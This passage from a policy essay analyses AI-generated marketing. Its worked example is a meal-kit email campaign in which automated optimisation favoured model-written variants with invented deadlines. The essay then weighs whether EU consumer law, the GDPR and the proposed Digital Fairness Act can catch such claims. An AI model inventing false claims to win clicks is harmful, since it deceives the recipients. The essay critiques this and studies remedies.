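Testing the model's drafts would show that 5% contained a false claim, but optimisation multiplied that rate by seven, so 35% of the emails contained one. The difference would be larger if the company later sent the winning email to everyone.

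One campaign cannot show that optimisation generally favours false claims, because a false variant might have won by luck. The vendor could check for a pattern in campaigns across its customers. If 5% of drafts were false in each of 200 campaigns and truthfulness had no effect on clicks, about 10 of the 200 winners would be false, with a standard deviation of about 3. Finding 25 false winners would then be very unlikely by chance.

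The next table shows what happened to the three groups, with rates per 10,000 people in brackets.

| | No email | Plain email | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Clicks | 0 | 400 (200) | 1,500 (250) |
| New subscriptions | 60 (30) | 100 (50) | 313 (52) |
| Cancellations after the second charge | 12 (6) | 20 (10) | 94 (16) |
| Subscribers who remain | 48 (24) | 80 (40) | 219 (37) |
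| Refund requests | 3 (1.5) | 5 (2.5) | 22 (3.7) |
| Complaints | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 45 (7.5) |

The adaptive test brought 25% more clicks per person than the plain email, but only 4% more subscriptions. After cancellations, it left the company with slightly fewer subscribers per 10,000 people than the plain email did. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives the company a commercial reason to look more closely at a result that looks like a success if judged by clicks.

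The complaints are the clearest sign of a problem. The difference is 5.5 per 10,000 people, and its standard error is:

√(45/60,000² + 4/20,000²) ≈ 0.00015, or 1.5 per 10,000

The difference is therefore more than three and a half standard errors from zero. For cancellations it is about two, and for refunds it is less than one, so this campaign alone would not show that the optimised emails caused more refunds. The company would need to combine about ten similar campaigns to detect a difference of that size reliably. A small business may never send that many, but a vendor with thousands of customers could combine their results within weeks.

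These comparisons cover the whole adaptive test, so they don't show whether the false claims or the pressure caused the complaints. Reading the complaints would help, since people angry about a deadline would probably mention it. The company could also compare the variants within the first 20,000 emails, which it assigned at random in equal numbers, although 500 people per variant is very few for outcomes this rare.

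Once the company knows that a variant makes a false claim, it has to stop sending it, even if the experiment is unfinished. In later campaigns it should score the variants before launch and remove the false ones. It could then measure the effect of the remaining variants by comparing the people who receive them with the groups that get no optimised messages. That effect would include the influence of pressure and of any false claims the scorers missed.

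The company may lose very little by removing false claims. The 33 unobjectionable variants may include the email about the halved delivery fee, which gets as many clicks as the one with the false deadline. If so, the adaptive test can select it instead.

The social media version is harder to test because the records are split between two companies. The platform can withhold advertisements from a random group, as Meta does in its lift tests, but it would need the meal-kit company to say which claims are true and to report who later cancelled or asked for a refund. The meal-kit company would need the platform to share every line it wrote in the company's name and how many people saw each one.

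## Whether general consumer and data protection law already closes the gap

No general rule in the EU or the US requires the meal-kit company to keep its 40 variants, score them for false claims or set aside a group that gets no email. Many businesses would say such a rule is unnecessary. Misleading advertising was illegal long before language models existed, and the old rules apply whatever tool produced the message.

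The strongest argument that existing law is enough has three premises. Consumer law applies to the message regardless of who wrote it, so an invented deadline is illegal whether it comes from a model or a copywriter. A business is responsible for its own marketing, so there is always someone to hold accountable. Regulators can demand a company's records, so they can find out what it sent. If all three premises are true, a special duty for AI marketing would add paperwork without protecting anyone.

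Large technology companies have used a similar argument against the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), an EU consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses the harms in question. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a statement for the industry association CCIA Europe, adds that authorities do not yet enforce the existing rules consistently. This is a fair point, because banning the same conduct again achieves little without enforcement.

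### The false deadline under EU consumer law

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is the EU's general law on marketing to consumers. It covers any commercial communication from a trader to a consumer, including emails and notifications, whether or not the consumer interacts with it. A practice can be unfair under any of four rules.

| Rule | What an authority has to show | "Your account closes tonight" |
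|---|---|---|
| Blacklist (Annex I) | The practice is on the list | Probably caught, as a false claim of limited time |
| Misleading practice | False or deceptive information that is likely to change an average consumer's transactional decision | Almost certainly caught |
| Aggressive practice | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs free choice and is likely to change a decision | Probably not caught |
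| General clause | A lack of professional diligence that is likely to materially distort consumers' behaviour | Not needed here |

The blacklist is the simplest route because it requires no proof of any effect on consumers. But the listed practice is falsely claiming that a product or its terms are available only for a limited time, in order to get an immediate decision. The company could argue that closing an account is different from withdrawing a product, and that nobody there was trying to get an immediate decision. Neither argument applies under the rule on misleading practices.

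The benchmark under that rule is an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Such a person would have no reason to doubt a company's statement about its own accounts. A transactional decision is one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, keep or give up a product. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the term also covers closely related steps, such as entering a shop. Clicking through to a sign-up page is probably the online equivalent, so the 1,000 extra clicks in the invented campaign could count as transactional decisions, along with the 60 extra subscriptions.

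Consumer law does not require proof of intent or of significant harm, the threshold in Article 5 of the AI Act that the campaign probably does not meet. In a 2015 case about a Hungarian cable company, the Court of Justice ruled that giving incorrect information can be a misleading practice even if it was a mistake and affected only one customer. Existing technology-neutral law therefore covers the false deadline.

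The argument is less convincing for messages that are true. One of the invented variants suggested that the company's cooks felt abandoned. The blacklist prohibits telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy, but this message mentioned only hurt feelings. The rule on aggressive practices doesn't help much either, because undue influence requires a position of power over the consumer, and a meal-kit company has little power over someone who has already left.

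Targeting is an even harder case. Suppose the company sets a real deadline for a discount, and the platform shows the offer mostly to people who respond badly to time pressure. The message is accurate, so any unfairness lies in the choice of recipients. The law firm Wiggin (2022), summarising the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, reports that persuasion techniques built from behavioural data and A/B tests "may be manipulative" and hence unfair, which leaves the matter to be argued case by case.

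An authority can assess a practice from the viewpoint of a particular group if the trader aimed at that group or could reasonably foresee that only its members would be susceptible. But an ad delivery system can find susceptible people without anyone defining them as a group. The European consumer organisation BEUC published a study (2021) arguing that the directive's categories of average, vulnerable and targeted consumers have shortcomings when companies profile people and influence their behaviour.

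The Commission's review of consumer law, the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, concluded that the law was not effective or clear enough on commercial personalisation, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. Industry groups dispute the basis for this conclusion in a joint letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which points out that the Commission's internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, found the evidence insufficiently robust. Weak evidence about the scale of the problem is a good reason to be cautious about expensive new duties, but it doesn't make the law on targeting any clearer.

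### When the business never saw the winning text

In the email version of the campaign, the vendor might have set clicks as the default objective, and the software might have sent the winning line without showing it to anyone at the meal-kit company. The company would probably still be liable, because the email went out in its name to sell its product, and the directive does not require the company to have known what the email said.

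Holding businesses liable for marketing they haven't read is a sensible starting point, because otherwise they would stop reading it to avoid liability. The case is less clear when a platform adds a line to a company's advertisement without telling the company. The company could argue by analogy with influencer marketing, where, according to Wiggin, editorial control is a factor in deciding whether the brand is liable for an influencer's posts. The analogy is imperfect because influencers speak under their own names, while the advertisement carries the company's name.

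Whether the vendor is liable depends on what it does. The directive's definition of a trader includes "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader". An agency that writes and sends the campaign would fit this description, and so might a vendor that runs the whole campaign as a service. A vendor that only licenses software is dealing with another business, and the directive doesn't cover transactions between traders.

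If the vendor's software produced the same false deadline for 10,000 licensees, authorities could bring 10,000 small cases, but the directive would not cover the vendor, the company best placed to fix the problem. In theory, the licensees could use their contracts to press the vendor for a fix. A supermarket chain with a legal department might do that, but a meal-kit company with €3,600 of refunds to pay will probably just change its settings. Somebody is always responsible for the message, but often it is a licensee that can fix the fault only in its own messages.

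### A message that only a few hundred people received

The main difficulty is that an authority has to find out about the false deadline. Once it does, the case is fairly easy, because the directive lets courts and authorities require traders to produce evidence that their factual claims are accurate, and the company has none.

In the invented pipeline test, 21,000 emails contained a false claim, and the whole adaptive test brought 45 complaints. If almost all of these concerned the false claims, about one in 500 recipients of those emails complained. If one complainant in 20 also writes to a consumer authority, the authority would receive about two letters on average, with an 88% chance of at least one. A false variant that lost the test after 500 emails would lead to an average of 0.05 letters, so there is about a 95% chance that the authority would never learn of it.

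If each of the vendor's 10,000 customers had one such losing variant, authorities across the EU would receive about 500 letters. Each letter would name a different company, and nothing in the emails would show that the same software was behind them.

Public archives help with this problem only where they exist. BEUC's *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025) calls complete ad repositories crucial for detecting scams and harmful content, but those repositories contain no emails. The European Consumer Centres Network (ECC-Net), which helps people with cross-border complaints, has observed that advertising, contracting and payment can each involve a different company, and that harmful practices often rely on "fast rotation of marketing content".

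Authorities can also look for violations themselves, for example by making test purchases, but they would face the same odds as any outside auditor with test accounts. The power to demand records is useful only if the records exist. The case against new rules is weakest here, because a company that deletes its losing variants after a month generally breaks no consumer law.

### What data protection law adds

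The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies because the campaign uses people's names, email addresses and past orders. A separate EU law on electronic communications requires consent for marketing emails, but it makes an exception for companies advertising similar products to their own customers, if those customers can opt out each time. The meal-kit company probably relies on that exception for its lapsed subscribers.

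Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing. The right is absolute, so a company cannot weigh its own interests against an objection. Once someone objects, the company must stop using their data for direct marketing, including any related profiling. It must also tell people about the right no later than its first communication with them.

The right to object to direct marketing can apply to social media too. In March 2025 Meta settled a British case by agreeing to stop using the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll's data to target advertisements at her. The UK's data protection regulator had supported her view that such advertisements are direct marketing. But an objection only stops future messages to the person who objects. It doesn't compensate someone who has already paid €60 because of a false deadline, or take other recipients off the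 list.

The right of access may be more useful to an investigator. If the company's log shows which variant Anna received, that entry is probably her personal data, and she can ask for a copy. A consumer group could ask 200 volunteers to make the same request, then use the replies to reconstruct part of the test. The group would learn little about variants that no volunteer received, and the company could have deleted the log before the requests arrived.

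Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. Companies may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

Software picks a variant for Anna without human involvement, but the consequence for her is one email about dinner. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that targeted advertising will often have no similarly significant effect, giving the example of a fashion advertisement shown to women of a certain age in Brussels. They also listed factors that could change that conclusion, including intrusive profiling and the use of known vulnerabilities.

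Much like Article 5 of the AI Act, Article 22 therefore leaves out the meal-kit campaign but could cover the lender that targets people in debt. The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law prevails if the AI Act bans an automated decision that meets one of the exceptions in Article 22, given that the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. Both probably apply, because an exception in Article 22 removes one legal obstacle to the lender's campaign without giving the lender a right to run it.

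Consent is another weak point. BEUC's 2021 study questioned whether people can give valid informed consent to this kind of data use. Even a recipient who understood the consent form would not know from it that next month's email would contain a made-up deadline. Data protection law governs how her data is used, but false claims in the email fall mostly under consumer law.

### The Digital Fairness Act

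The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its most important effect may be on enforcement, because the Commission could investigate large cross-border infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. If a vendor's software produced the same false deadline across the EU, a single authority could at least notice, though the meal-kit company's campaign would normally be too small for the Commission.

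Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Unlike the similar ban in the Digital Services Act, it would clearly apply to the meal-kit company's sign-up page. The wording of an email is less certain to count as part of an interface.

The DFA would also add ten digital dark patterns to the blacklist. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) gives false claims that a product has almost sold out as an example of what the proposal would ban. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the civil rights network EDRi, accepts that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design but notes that the practices have spread anyway. She attributes this to regulators having had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments.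 Outright bans would make cases cheaper to bring, which answers part of CCIA Europe's demand to enforce existing law first.

CCIA Europe also has more specific objections. Peters quotes its head of policy, who fears that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could also cover reminders to switch on security features. The association also opposes broadening the definition of vulnerability to include misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment, arguing that companies might have to monitor people to find out who is in distress. That is a real danger for a company that knows little about its customers, but the objection is much weaker for a platform that already bases its predictions on thousands of past actions per person.

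Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's proposed power to update the digital part of the blacklist. They argue that the power should cover the whole list, so that the law stays technology-neutral.

On advertising, Article 12 would extend the Digital Services Act's bans on profiling minors and on targeting with sensitive data to traders that are not platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Article 12 omits this ban, so a platform that shows deadlines to the people most susceptible to them would still face only the general rules. The German journalist Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"),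 criticises the proposal for leaving people unprotected against online tracking and the trade in personal data.

The proposal doesn't appear to require companies to keep variants or record optimisation objectives, so it would make the false deadline easier to punish but not much easier to find.

### Duties triggered by exposure

Legislators could instead base duties on the number of people a system reaches, whether or not those people interact with it. Qiu and Mei argue that commercial influence in AI assistants should be identifiable, measurable and contestable, meaning that people should be able to tell that it occurred, estimate what would have happened without it, and discount or reverse its effects. None of these requirements depends on a conversation, so legislators could apply them to any system that sends optimised messages to, say, 100,000 people.

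BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) goes further, proposing that businesses switch off personalised offers by default and that the EU consider banning personalised advertising. That would protect people who never open a settings page, but it would also remove some useful messages. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* points out that personalised marketing can be more relevant and informative as well as more manipulative.

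A duty to notify every recipient would be cheap to comply with but would probably do little good. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that the DFA's off switches for addictive features could end up like cookie banners, which annoyed people until their annoyance was used as an argument against privacy law. Putting "software chose this wording" at the foot of every marketing email would invite the same reaction. A right to ask the company what a claim is based on would be more useful to the few people who want to know.

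Exposure duties also raise free speech questions, especially in the United States. The Supreme Court gives misleading commercial speech no constitutional protection, so a ban on false deadlines is safe. Truthful advertising is protected, and compelled disclosures are easiest to defend when they are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from applying a law that made news sites publish and keep information about the political advertisements they carried. That case involved political speech and the press rather than product marketing such as meal kits. A state that required public archives of all optimised marketing should still expect a challenge, though it could more easily defend a requirement to keep confidential records.

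### Records of variants and objectives

A duty to keep records would address the weakest premise directly. The company or its vendor would keep each variant that reached the public, the number of recipients, the dates and the optimisation objective, and show them to an authority on request. These records would also provide evidence for any assessment like the "Behavioural Design Impact Assessment" that EDRi (2025) has discussed. BEUC also proposes adjusting the burden of proof in consumers' favour. This might have a similar effect, because a company that had to prove its marketing was fair would want to keep the evidence.

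The usual objection is the cost to small firms. Storage is trivial, since the text of 40 emails takes up less than a megabyte and the vendor's software already holds it. Checking the claims costs more, about €60 for 40 emails at three minutes each and €30 an hour. But the retailer in the experiments by Fang and colleagues sent nearly 2.7 million versions. Checking each one would take about 135,000 hours, so requiring it would amount to a ban on sending that many. Checking a random sample of 4,000 would take 200 hours. The sensible rule is to have vendors keep everything and large senders check a sample, with no new paperwork for businesses that send only a few versions and have read them.

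Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publication than to record-keeping. Publishing a list of variants with their click rates would show competitors which arguments work, and the General Court upheld the ad repositories partly because they leave out such results. Showing the list only to regulators and vetted researchers solves most of this problem, although the risk of leaks grows with the number of authorities that hold copies.

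A log of who received which message, and why, could also harm the people it is meant to protect by revealing that someone is in debt or responds to fear. The GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. For most purposes, counts of recipients are enough, because a person who complains can supply their own copy of the message. Counts don't work for text written around one person's purchases, or for very small groups, where "12 people with missed payments in one town" may identify them. They also make it harder to investigate discrimination, which requires some information about recipients. Keeping individual logs briefly and counts for longer would be a reasonable compromise, but it would miss some cases.

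### Duties on suppliers

The DFA contains a model for shared responsibility. Under Article 11(6), a brand that pays an influencer would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencer follows the disclosure rules. A supplier duty for marketing software would work in the opposite direction, making the toolmaker responsible to the business and its customers. There appears to be no prominent proposal for exactly this duty, although it would deal with the 10,000 licensees better than any rule aimed at them.

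The objection in the Rytr case also applies here: makers of general tools can't be held responsible for every lie their customers write. A vendor liable for every false claim would have to read its customers' marketing, and it might block truthful claims about deadlines to be safe. Large vendors could absorb that cost more easily than small ones, so the rule could also reduce competition.

A narrower duty would avoid most of this. A vendor that learns its software invented a claim for one customer would have to check whether the same fault affected others, correct it and warn them, as a car maker does with a faulty brake. The vendor would not have to judge whether any particular deadline is real, only whether its software adds deadlines that nobody supplied. The main drawback is that vendors would have a reason not to look for faults, so the duty would have to include some routine testing.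 It would also have to fall on whichever company connects the model to the mailing list, because the developer of a downloaded model has no contact with the businesses it would need to warn.
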